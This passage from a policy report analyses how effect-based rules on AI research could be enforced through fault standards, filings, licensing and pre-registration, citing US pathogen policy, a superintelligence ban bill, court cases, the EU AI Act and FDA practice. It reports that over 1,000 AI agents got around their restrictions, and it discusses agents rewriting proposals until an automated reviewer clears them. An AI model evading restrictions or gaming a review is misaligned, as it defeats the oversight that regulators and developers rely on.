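Biologists who modify pathogens face the same difficulty, since they may not know how dangerous a modified virus is until they have made it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also significantly harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one.

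None of the seven effects has a minimum size, so "increasing transmissibility" on its own would cover an increase of 1%. The condition about consequences sets the threshold, as the figure of 1.25 does in the running rule. One of the policy's examples of such consequences is a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system. Reviewers should also weigh any contribution to vaccines and other countermeasures, a separate benefit of a kind that capability research often lacks.

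The three verbs set different tests. "Seeks" is a test of purpose, and it applies however unlikely success is. "Has a substantial risk of achieving" is a test of probability beforehand, and running the risk is itself the offence. This resembles recklessness but doesn't require the researcher to have been aware of the risk. "Achieves" is a test of outcome only, with no fault standard, so a team with no dangerous aim and every reason to expect a harmless result can find that it has done prohibited research.

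Such a team faces milder consequences than the definition suggests. If at any time research may meet the definition, the principal investigator must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency and two bodies inside the institution within 24 hours. (NIH, the US medical research agency, had earlier included a duty to stop and report in a coronavirus grant to the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance.) The policy penalizes failure "to recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous research. Penalties include revocation of current funding and up to five years without federal life sciences money, for the institution as well as the investigator. An investigator who reports a surprising result at once would probably keep her funding for other work, though no clause guarantees it.

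The words "to recognize" introduce another fault standard. An investigator who saw the result and hid it is plainly at fault, but one who misread an assay and never realised what she had made is also at fault, because she failed to recognise it. Applied to the optimizer, this standard would make it an offence to measure the gain badly, which would reduce the temptation to avoid measuring large gains.

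### The buffer of "potential" research

The U.S. Government policy has a middle category between prohibited and ordinary research. This is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund it after a new federal board has reviewed the proposal and recommended it. The board has 90 days where practicable, or 30 in an expedited review for emergencies and national security. The investigator must supply a risk-benefit assessment and a plan with changes to the experiment that "ensure" no dangerous research will take place. If an experiment has a 3% chance of a dangerous outcome, the investigator cannot ensure this unless the changes reduce that chance to nearly zero.

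Under the policy, research generally "has the potential" to produce an outcome only if people with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will happen, but an outcome they think is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. This definition is sensible because a researcher can ask colleagues before she starts. The wording elsewhere is less careful. The buffer uses "could potentially", which in ordinary English includes the highly unlikely. An investigator without board review must stop work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research, which applies the idea of potential twice.

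"Substantial risk" has no definition, although it marks the policy's most important boundary, between research that needs review and research that loses its funding. Most of the portfolio is still easy to sort. The routine experiments, at 0.2%, are presumably highly unlikely to cross the limit and would need no review. The promising ones, at 3%, probably belong in the buffer, and the bold ones, at 55%, surely carry a substantial risk. But the optimizer, at 20%, could fall on either side of the boundary. The buffer makes that uncertainty less dangerous for an honest researcher, who can send the proposal to the board and get an answer. This works only if the board can handle all the proposals that nervous researchers send.

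### Written attestations and audits

Before applying for money, investigators must decide whether their research meets either definition and attest to their answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate, and the agency checks the answers. The federal board may randomly audit up to 25% of the negative attestations each year.

If researchers filed a negative attestation for each of the 900 routine experiments in the portfolio, the board could audit up to 225 of them. On average, fewer than one of those 225 experiments would cross the limit. If one did, the board would still find its attestation correct, because 0.2% was the right forecast of its chance of crossing. Audits are better at catching researchers who lie. A researcher who files one false attestation has at most a 25% chance of being audited on it, but one who files five has about a 76%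 chance of at least one audit.

Attestations also bring in a fault standard from another law. Funding contracts must state that compliance with the policy is material to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an institution that signs without checking could owe far more than the grant. An honest researcher whose forecast turns out wrong has not made a false statement if she attested to her judgement of the risk and didn't promise a result. Drafters of AI rules could copy this. A statement such as "we estimate the chance of crossing the limit at 2%" can be true even if the research later crosses it.

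### What changed from the 2024 policy

The 2026 policy replaces the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). The older policy had two categories. One combined a list of agents and toxins with a list of worrying experimental outcomes, so it didn't apply to research on unlisted organisms. The other covered pathogens with pandemic potential and applied to work reasonably anticipated to create a more dangerous one. Research in either category went to reviewers, who could allow it with safeguards.

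Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach centred on the potential consequences of research. The U.S. Government policy calls this a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. In this report's terms, an effect-based rule has replaced a partly list-based one. The 2024 policy was already effect-based for the most dangerous pathogens, so the change is smaller than those labels suggest.

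The fault standard changed less than the scope. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in almost the same words that now define "has the potential", including the non-trivial likelihood and the exclusion of outcomes that experts think highly unlikely. The old test for sending research to review is now the test for the buffer. The new parts are the word "achieves" and the outright prohibition above the buffer, which uses the undefined term "substantial risk". Researchers now have two difficult probabilities to judge instead of one.

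There is little experience to show how well either the older or the newer wording works. The 2024 policy took effect in May 2025, the same week an executive order called for its replacement. For the new policy, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days from the July release to publish guidance, and kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold in the meantime.

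The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to do under any safeguards. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such work and stresses its enforcement and independent review. The government's argument is reasonable for banning experiments that *seek* a dangerous outcome. It is weaker for banning experiments that carry a "substantial risk" of one, because we can't say that an experiment's dangers always exceed its benefits without knowing how likely the dangers are.

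Many scientists object to the breadth of the policy. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that shutting down research in broadly defined categories would hurt the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asks what gap in the existing safeguards another oversight committee would fill. Their concern about broad language is partly about fault standards, because a scientist who can't tell a non-trivial risk from a substantial one may drop work that the board would have approved. Clearer definitions would help, but they wouldn't satisfy critics who think the prohibited experiments are worth doing.

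The policy works through federal grants, which limits what AI drafters can borrow from it. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would need new legislation. Frontier AI companies have other sources of money, so a five-year ban on grants would barely affect them. A rule for them would need fines, loss of permission to operate, or prison.

### Prison terms in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

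Sanders and Casar's bill includes prison penalties. Its effect test applies to AI systems, so it would cover the researcher with the optimizer only through the model she trained. Their summary gives two definitions of superintelligence. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

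The wider prohibition covers "precursor" characteristics. Reason reports that the bill has six and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even for internal use. Besides the capacity to automate AI research, the list includes a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions, according to Roll Call.

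Reason reports that the criminal penalties in the bill's full text cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors' earlier summary described penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and in American criminal law an attempt normally requires intent. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compares the 20-year maximum for individuals to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an AI developer, unlike someone who knowingly builds a nuclear weapon, may learn what a model can do only by training and testing it.

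A recklessness standard makes sense given the sponsors' view of the industry. Sanders told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where AI may go next, according to Roll Call. If that is true, a knowledge standard would excuse most companies. His office also says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had got around their restrictions. Under a knowledge standard, the company would have had a defence for that whole period.

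But a recklessness standard may do little to separate careful developers from careless ones. Reason points out that the sponsors have said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that view, any company training a stronger model is aware of a substantial risk that it will have a banned characteristic. The standard would then protect a small developer who was truly surprised, but almost no frontier developers.

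The ban on possession weakens that protection too. Suppose a developer sees no warning signs while training a model, then tests it and finds a precursor characteristic. She was not reckless in developing the model, but she now knowingly possesses it. The Model Penal Code treats possession as an act only if the person has been aware of having the thing for long enough to get rid of it. An AI rule would need something similar, such as a set number of days to report the system and secure or delete it.

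Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When asked how that ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Reason found that it uses the term only once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would have to define the term, and could also set a fault standard.

### Fair notice

Due process under the US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), officers of a company that sold turpentine and rosin had been convicted under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court had recently read the act as forbidding only *unreasonable* restraints of trade, and the officers argued that nobody could tell in advance which restraints would count as unreasonable. The Court reversed the convictions because of errors in the jury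 instructions, but it rejected this argument. Justice Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases where a person's fate depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

In Holmes's example, causing a death may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous the act was by common experience in the circumstances the person knew. Much like the cut-offs above, this test concerns the situation before the act, but it also requires relevant common experience. People know roughly how dangerous it is to fire a gun into a crowd, but for a new kind of optimizer, researchers may have only a handful of doubtful precedents.

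In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court found a risk standard too vague. A federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for certain people caught with guns if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Courts had to judge the risk in an imagined "ordinary case" of the earlier crime, whatever the defendant had actually done. The Court struck the clause down because it left unclear both how to estimate that risk and how much risk was enough. Quoting *Nash*, the Court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

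On that reasoning, the missing definition in the pathogen policy would probably not invalidate even a criminal law, since reviewers would apply the policy to a particular experiment. An AI rule would be easier to challenge if courts judged the risk of a typical optimizer experiment and ignored what the researcher knew about hers. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is more open to challenge because it sets no level of risk and superintelligence has never been created. A court could still uphold the bill by reading its six characteristics as a complete list, although words such as "greatly accelerate" would remain imprecise.

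An outcome test without a fault standard leaves the researcher with a different problem: she can't find out in March whether her result will cross the threshold. The test itself is clear if it sets a threshold of 1.25 and states the reference method and scale. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a law is vague when people can't tell what fact makes them guilty, and that difficulty in proving the fact doesn't make it vague. The researcher knows which fact would make her guilty, so the strict version of the rule might pass a vagueness challenge more easily than a version with "substantial risk", even though it gives her less practical guidance.

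A vague criminal law is worse when it also doesn't require fault. *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) concerned a Pennsylvania law that made doctors criminally liable if they failed to take special care when there was "sufficient reason to believe" a fetus might be viable. Doctors disagreed about the probabilities, and a doctor who made an honest judgement could still be guilty. The Supreme Court found the law void for vagueness, partly because it didn't require fault. That reasoning didn't depend on the abortion right, which the Court has since withdrawn, and it applies fairly directly to a researcher whose expert colleagues can't agree on a forecast.

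European law takes a similar approach through the principle of legal certainty. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that people must be able to foresee the legal consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with advice if necessary. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacies could sell argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The court found no violation and said that professionals can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. AI developers would presumably be held to that higher standard.

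In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged an EU directive that penalised pollution from ships caused by "serious negligence", a term the directive didn't define. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive and took the term to mean an obvious breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met, given their knowledge and abilities. For an AI researcher, this would include ignoring a pilot that showed a gain of 1.4. It would be much harder to describe a 3% forecast as an obvious breach.

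A law that imposes prison terms on either side of the Atlantic would be safest if it set a numerical threshold for the gain, defined the probability by a number or an expert test, and required at least recklessness. Negligence should be enough for fines or loss of a licence. Whether the law should also penalise crossing the limit without fault is mainly a question of economics and incentives.

### States and their promises

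A treaty binds governments, so it needs a version of the fault standard that applies to them. Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. A doctor normally has an obligation of conduct, which is to treat the patient competently, and does not breach it merely because the patient dies. A seller who promises to deliver a car by Friday has an obligation of result, and breaches it if the car is late, even after trying hard to deliver it on time.

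International courts usually treat a state's duty to prevent what private people do as an obligation of conduct. In its 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, but not to succeed. The court added that a state breaks this duty only if the genocide actually happens. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea similarly held that a state sponsoring a mining company must do its utmost to make the company comply, but isn't automatically liable for every violation.

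MIRI's draft treaty obliges governments to "prevent" banned research. Read in the same way, this would require them to pass laws, inspect labs and act on warnings. If a private lab crossed the limit, the government would be in breach only if it had been careless. If a government lab crossed it, that would be the state's own act, and a promise not to carry out banned research would look much more like an obligation of result.

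Suppose the running portfolio is one country's research and its government enforces the 3% cut-off perfectly, stopping all 100 promising and bold experiments. The 900 remaining routine experiments would still produce an expected 1.8 crossings a year, with about an 84% chance of at least one. Under an obligation of result, the government would therefore still break the treaty in about five years out of six, even with perfect enforcement. Under an obligation of conduct it would comply, but the other parties would have to trust its forecasts or inspect them.

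## Requiring notice or approval before the experiment

A duty to file before the run applies in March, while the researcher with the new optimizer can still decide not to go ahead. The duty can take three forms, from weakest to strongest. With plain notice, she tells the authority what she plans and may start the same day. With a waiting period, she files, waits a fixed time and may then start unless the authority objects. With licensing, she can't start until the authority approves.

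Requiring only notice does not by itself prevent experiments from crossing the threshold, though it helps inspectors know where to look. Requiring a waiting period or a licence gives the authority a chance to stop an experiment before it begins, but also delays experiments that would have stayed below the threshold.

### What triggers the duty

The duty to file could depend on the forecast, the topic or the compute. A forecast trigger fits an effect-based rule most closely, and nuclear testing treaties have required notice based on a test's planned yield. If everyone who forecasts at least a 3% chance of a crossing has to file, the running portfolio produces 100 filings a year, which cover 8.2 of the 10 expected crossings. But a researcher can lower her estimate to avoid filing, and an inspector who later finds the unfiled experiment has to prove what the researcher should have predicted.

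A requirement to give notice or get approval is much easier to check if it depends on a list of topics rather than on expected effects. If the list includes new optimizers, a researcher testing one must file regardless of the result she expects. The list still covers harmless work and misses unforeseen methods. But covering too much does less harm here than in a prohibition, because a harmless experiment on a listed topic needs only a form and perhaps a wait. A drafter can therefore write the list broadly and keep the effect test for the prohibition.

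The EU's AI Act combines an effect test with a compute trigger. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classified as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can run that test on a model that doesn't exist yet, so the act presumes high-impact capabilities once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will, and the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 52* keeps that deadline. The developer can continue training without approval, but must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

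Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's training compute before starting the main pretraining run. For standard large language models, the estimate is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer would have to notify. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. A developer whose estimate is below the limit should keep monitoring compute and notify if the total later exceeds it.

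None of this would cover the optimizer. The Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises a New York Times report that the act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission's exclusion makes sense in a law about models, but it leaves out the work that an effect-based research rule is meant to control. A compute trigger low enough to include that work, say 10¹⁹ FLOP, would also cover much ordinary research.

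A fixed compute figure also goes out of date, because more and more ordinary models exceed it as chips get cheaper. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary, and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the figure within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

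### What to file, and who else might read it

An EU notification need only include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. A developer who wants to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities has to supply more, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises adding details of the architecture, data processing and training techniques.

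An authority would need that second kind of filing to judge the optimizer, including her pilot results, her reference method and probably her code. But any information that helps an official forecast the result would also help a rival reproduce the idea.

The whole collection of filings would be more sensitive than any single one, because sorting it by forecast would give a ranked list of the field's most promising untested ideas. Anyone who stole the ten bold filings from the running portfolio and ran them all could expect 5.5 crossings. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. He also describes, as an example, a verification body staffed by representatives of signatory countries, so some of the people reading a lab's plans might come from a rival state. Refusing an experiment would also leak information, since it suggests that officials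 expect the idea to work.

AI developers in the EU file through the EU SEND platform, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes as protecting confidentiality, but this does little against an insider at the authority. Leaving the detailed protocol at the lab would protect it better, because the authority would hold only the forecast, the topic and its own decision, which are much less useful to a thief. Scher suggests something similar for code review, where an automated tool would report only findings relevant to compliance and show human inspectors no proprietary details.

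### How long to wait, and what silence means

The best-known waiting period in research applies to testing new drugs on people in the United States. The company or institution running the trial must first send an application to the drug regulator, the FDA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect without explicit approval 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold" or allows an earlier start.

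That default doesn't apply to every trial. For trials that involve an exception from informed consent, such as some emergency research, the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require written authorization, which the FDA must grant or refuse within 30 days. A sponsor also needs permission to proceed once the FDA has imposed a hold. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the FDA must answer within 30 days of receiving a sponsor's complete response to its objections, but the sponsor has to keep waiting if the agency misses that deadline.

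The drafter of an AI rule could divide experiments in a similar way. The 90 promising experiments, each with a 3% chance of crossing the limit, could start if the authority did not respond within 30 days of notice. The ten bold ones, each with a 55% chance, would need written approval. Refusing all ten would prevent an expected 5.5 crossings but also block an expected 4.5 lawful experiments.

A short review deadline doesn't guarantee a short delay, because the applicant also has to prepare the filing. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who heads the agency's centre for biological products, writes that sponsors afraid of a hold routinely submit more data than they need. The agency blames unclear requirements. An effect-based rule would probably have the same problem, because no researcher could be sure how much evidence would be enough to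 show that a gain will stay below 1.25. The FDA is now testing a remedy, described in pharmaphorum's *FDA unveils framework for its expedited IND pilot* (2026), in which sponsors work with outside research institutions and submit applications in parts. The aim is to save six to 12 months.

Even a 30-day wait is long for an experiment that takes one day, and the delay matters most when each experiment depends on the last. With a 90-day wait, like the normal limit for the US pathogen board, a researcher could run only about four such experiments a year. A government that wants to slow AI research may not mind, but the wait would equally delay work that has no chance of crossing the limit.

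### If the authority approves and the forecast is wrong

Suppose the researcher files her 20% forecast, the authority lets her proceed, and she measures a gain of 1.3. If the approval gives her no legal protection, she would have been better off disclosing less, because under a recklessness standard her filing would be the prosecutor's best evidence that she knew about the risk. Researchers would soon learn to understate the risk in their filings, forecasting 2% instead of 20%.

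Drug regulators mostly avoid this by deciding what a sponsor may do next. The FDA can put a hold on an ongoing trial, and it can propose to terminate one that departs substantially from the protocol the sponsor submitted. A sponsor who followed the protocol and got a bad result would normally have to stop, but the bad result isn't itself a violation.

Under the AI Act, a developer that contests the presumption must still meet its duties while the European Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. A model that turned out much stronger than forecast would presumably count as such a change. Being wrong has relatively mild consequences for the developer under the Act, which imposes safety duties, whereas an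 effect-based research rule could impose a prison sentence.

In the optimizer example, an approval could cover the experiment the researcher described, whatever its result, and end when she measures an effect above the limit. She would then need new permission to repeat or extend the work. Scher makes a related argument for reviewing research plans in advance, which is that a violation would mean either that the authority had misclassified the plan or that the researcher had evaded the process. Punishing her for the authority's mistake would be hard to justify. But an approval shouldn't protect someone who got it by giving a dishonest forecast or leaving out an alarming pilot.

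### What reviewers can judge

An authority has no special ability to predict results, because it would recruit its reviewers from the same population as the researchers who did no better than chance in the test by Wen, Si and colleagues. Over time it might do somewhat better than a single lab if labs reported their results as well as their plans. It would then see every lab's failures and could calculate base rates that no lab could calculate alone.

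Reviewers can still do useful work without predicting the gain. The FDA doesn't need to know whether a drug will work before it allows a trial. It can stop a trial for reasons such as unreasonable risk to patients, missing safety information or, in later trials, a design that clearly can't meet its objectives. A reviewer of AI research could similarly check whether the researcher tuned her reference method properly, ran the pilot to the end of its learning-rate schedule, and used an error estimate that matches her past record. If the researcher assumed a standard deviation of 0.05 when her past errors averaged 0.20, the reviewer would have good grounds to send the plan back.

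### How EU competition law gave up on notification

European competition law once used mandatory filing on a large scale. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community prohibited anticompetitive agreements between companies, but allowed exemptions for those whose benefits outweighed the harm. This test was also based on effects and left plenty of room for disagreement. Regulation 17 of 1962 gave the European Commission the sole power to grant exemptions, and companies that wanted one generally had to notify the Commission of their agreement. Notification protected them from fines for what they did under the agreement, as they had described it, until the Commission decided.

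Filing was an easy precaution that few lawyers would advise a client to skip, and companies made so many filings that by 1967 the Commission had a backlog of more than 37,000 cases. It responded with block exemptions, regulations that exempt a whole category of agreements if they meet stated conditions, and it excluded agreements of minor importance. It also closed many files with "comfort letters", informal statements that it saw no reason to act. These were quicker than decisions but didn't bind national courts.

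The filings also did little to expose serious violations, because members of a secret cartel don't file. In a 1999 white paper, the Commission reported that in 35 years it had issued only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about. Regulation 1/2003 abolished the notification system in May 2004. Companies now use block exemptions, guidelines and past decisions to assess their own agreements, and they bear the risk of getting it wrong.

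The same pattern seems likely under an AI rule that offers protection in exchange for a filing. Cautious researchers would file everything, while a lab that planned to break the rule would not file. Block exemptions for harmless topics, such as common learning-rate schedules, look useful here as well. If exemptions covered all 900 routine experiments in the portfolio, the authority would accept an expected 1.8 crossings a year and have 100 filings left to read.

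Copying the move to self-assessment would be harder. By 2004, companies could consult four decades of decisions and court judgments, while those covered by a new AI rule would have none. This is a reason to require filings in the early years, when the authority needs to learn which experiments are harmless, and to plan from the start to exempt those experiments.

EU merger control still uses notification. Companies must file if their turnover exceeds set amounts, and they can't complete the merger while they wait. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review, and if it misses the deadline, the merger counts as approved. The system handles a few hundred filings a year, largely because companies can look up their turnover. An effect-based research rule has no trigger that is as easy to check.

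### The review load on the running portfolio

The number of filings pending at any time equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each one waits. With a 90-day review and 100 filings a year, about 25 are pending (100 × 90/365). If every experiment in the portfolio needs a filing, about 247 are pending.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how long each filing takes to review. The table uses three working days per filing and 220 working days a year per reviewer. Both figures are invented, as is the portfolio.

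| Filings a year | Pending with a 30-day review | Pending with a 90-day review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 25 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 247 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 822 | 2,466 | 136 |
| 100,000 | 8,219 | 24,658 | 1,364 |

Reading the 900 routine filings would take about 12 reviewers and prevent very little. Each filing has the same 0.2% forecast, so 1.8 crossings are expected among them, but reviewers could not tell which experiments to stop. Results reported afterwards would still help estimate base rates.

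The EU's AI Office has about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises. On these assumptions, 40 reviewers with no other duties could handle about 2,900 filings a year. That is enough for almost three portfolios if researchers file everything, or 29 if they file only at 3% and above.

The pending figures hold only if the authority keeps up with filings. If those 40 reviewers received 3,500 filings a year, the backlog would grow by almost 600 annually, and after five years a new filing would wait about a year. Under licensing, this overload would amount to an unofficial ban. If silence meant consent, about one filing in six would go through unread. The FDA has designed its procedures partly around this pressure. It defends quick holds in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* as suited to a process that gives reviewers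 little time to decide.

### When AI agents run the experiments

The lower rows of the table may be the realistic ones, because Scher expects AI systems to conduct a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. If agents multiplied the portfolio by 100, it would contain 100,000 experiments a year and, at the same rates, produce 1,000 crossings. Even a 3% trigger would produce 10,000 filings. The rates might well change, because agents could run many more trivial checks or get better at choosing good ideas.

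A waiting period also encourages agents to file experiments they will probably never run. Suppose an agent has ten options at each step and wants to take three steps without waiting. It would have to file 10 first steps, 100 second steps and 1,000 third steps, a total of 1,110 filings for three experiments. Writing them would take the agent almost no effort, so the authority would probably need to charge a fee or limit the number of open filings per lab.

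Automating the review too, as Scher suggests for research plans, would solve the problem of speed, but accuracy is harder to achieve. The 77%-accurate tool assumed earlier would flag about 23,500 of the 100,000 experiments and wrongly clear about 230 crossings. The authority would need about 320 reviewers to check every flagged filing, and without any checks the tool would block more than 22,000 lawful experiments a year.

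Some applicants would also try to fool an automated reviewer, for example by having an agent rewrite a proposal until it was cleared. The authority would therefore have to limit resubmissions and compare the filing with the code that actually ran. Scher's conditions for AI code review are that the reviewing system must not be open to manipulation, must not sabotage the process and must be good at the task. A tool that could reliably tell which experiments will produce large gains would also be extremely valuable to anyone trying to produce them, so the authority would have to guard it as closely as the filings.

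Approving whole programmes would cut the load much further. One application could cover a series of related experiments. A US drug application can similarly cover several studies, and the FDA can put one on hold without stopping the rest. If labs grouped the 100,000 experiments into 200 programmes of 500, only about 49 applications would be pending under a 90-day review.

But small risks add up within a programme. If each of 500 routine experiments has a 0.2% chance of crossing the limit, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Every experiment would be well below the 3% cut-off, but the programme would be riskier than a single bold experiment. If the authority applied the 3% cut-off to programmes instead, it could approve at most 15 routine experiments in each.

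Agents also make a programme harder to describe in advance, since each result determines what they try next. A permit couldn't list the experiments, but it could limit the kinds of change an agent may test, the scale of each run and the total compute. It would also have to state what the agent must do when a result is higher than expected.

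## Registering the prediction and the protocol in advance

Pre-registration adds a dated record of what the researcher expected. Suppose the researcher with the new optimizer files her 20% forecast in March. By June everyone knows the gain was 1.3, and in hindsight her pilot looks like an obvious warning. The filing lets a court judge her good faith by what she believed in March, without reconstructing it from old messages. A notice that she planned to test an optimizer, with no forecast, wouldn't show what she expected.

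*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that some pre-registration systems include a review of the plan and others only store it. Scher proposes a reviewed version for AI. High-risk organisations and researchers would register their plans for controlled research with the verification authorities, who could automate the screening. Scher expects this mainly to stop people from doing restricted research by accident. It may also make it harder for anyone who skipped registration to plead a misunderstanding. Scher cites as American precedents the ethics boards that review research on human subjects and the FDA's review of clinical trials, and thinks automation could make the process much faster than either.

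Scher concedes that effects are hard to predict. This weakens the screening but matters less for the record, since an honest forecast can still turn out wrong. Scher's proposal covers research plans but doesn't mention forecasts, so a drafter who wants the record would have to ask for forecasts too.

### What the filing should contain

For the optimizer, a useful filing would contain:

- **Method:** the code, including the rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as models grow.
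- **Baseline:** the reference method, with the settings she has tuned for it.
- **Compute:** the size and number of the planned runs, and the scale at which she will measure the gain.
- **Prediction:** a best estimate of 1.15, a standard deviation of 0.10 in the log gain, and the resulting 20% chance of a crossing.
- **Stopping rule:** how often she will measure, and which result ends the run.
- **History:** every pilot she has already run on the idea.

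The last item comes from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), which offers a template for behavioural experiments on language models. Researchers must disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and which models they tested before settling on the registered design, and attest that they haven't begun collecting data. In ordinary science, these disclosures expose people who searched for an impressive result. Under an effect-based rule, a lab would instead be tempted to repeat the pilot until one version looked harmless and file only that one.

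The baseline also needs to be chosen in advance, for a similar reason. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. The running rule assumes that nobody disputes a measured gain, but under a real rule, a lab with an unwelcome result could look for a baseline that brings the gain below 1.25.

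### Fixing the date without revealing the content

The filing would be valuable to a rival, so the lab may prefer to keep it and give the authority only a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct another file that produces it. If a dispute arises, the lab hands over the filing and the authority recomputes the hash. A match shows that the lab hasn't changed the filing since March.

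The researcher should add a long random number to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who knew everything in the filing except the forecast could hash a version with each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

A hash doesn't stop a lab from filing two documents, one forecasting 1% and the other 50%, and later revealing whichever suits it. The authority should therefore issue one number per experiment, accept one hash for each number and require the lab to eventually reveal the document behind every hash. Officials also can't read a hashed document to screen it, so a sensible compromise is for the lab to file the topic and forecast openly and hash the method.

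A hash also doesn't prove that the experiment hadn't already happened. The authority needs a reliable start date too, and dates supplied by researchers can be changed later, as has happened in medicine. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, examined 11,908 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry. In 235 of them, or 2%, someone had later changed the start date, which made a late registration appear to be on time. About two-thirds of those changes came after the trial had ended. Some may have been honest corrections, but none of the 113 related publications that the team checked mentioned the change. For AI experiments, the computers running them could record the start times. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a lab's code, kept for later audit, and the same ledger could link each run to its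 filing.

### How well registration has worked in medicine

Medical journals began to require registration for trials that enrolled their first patient after 1 July 2005, and compliance has improved slowly. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* reports that, among trials led by German university hospitals and listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the share registered on time rose from 33% for trials started in 2006 to 75% for those started in 2018.

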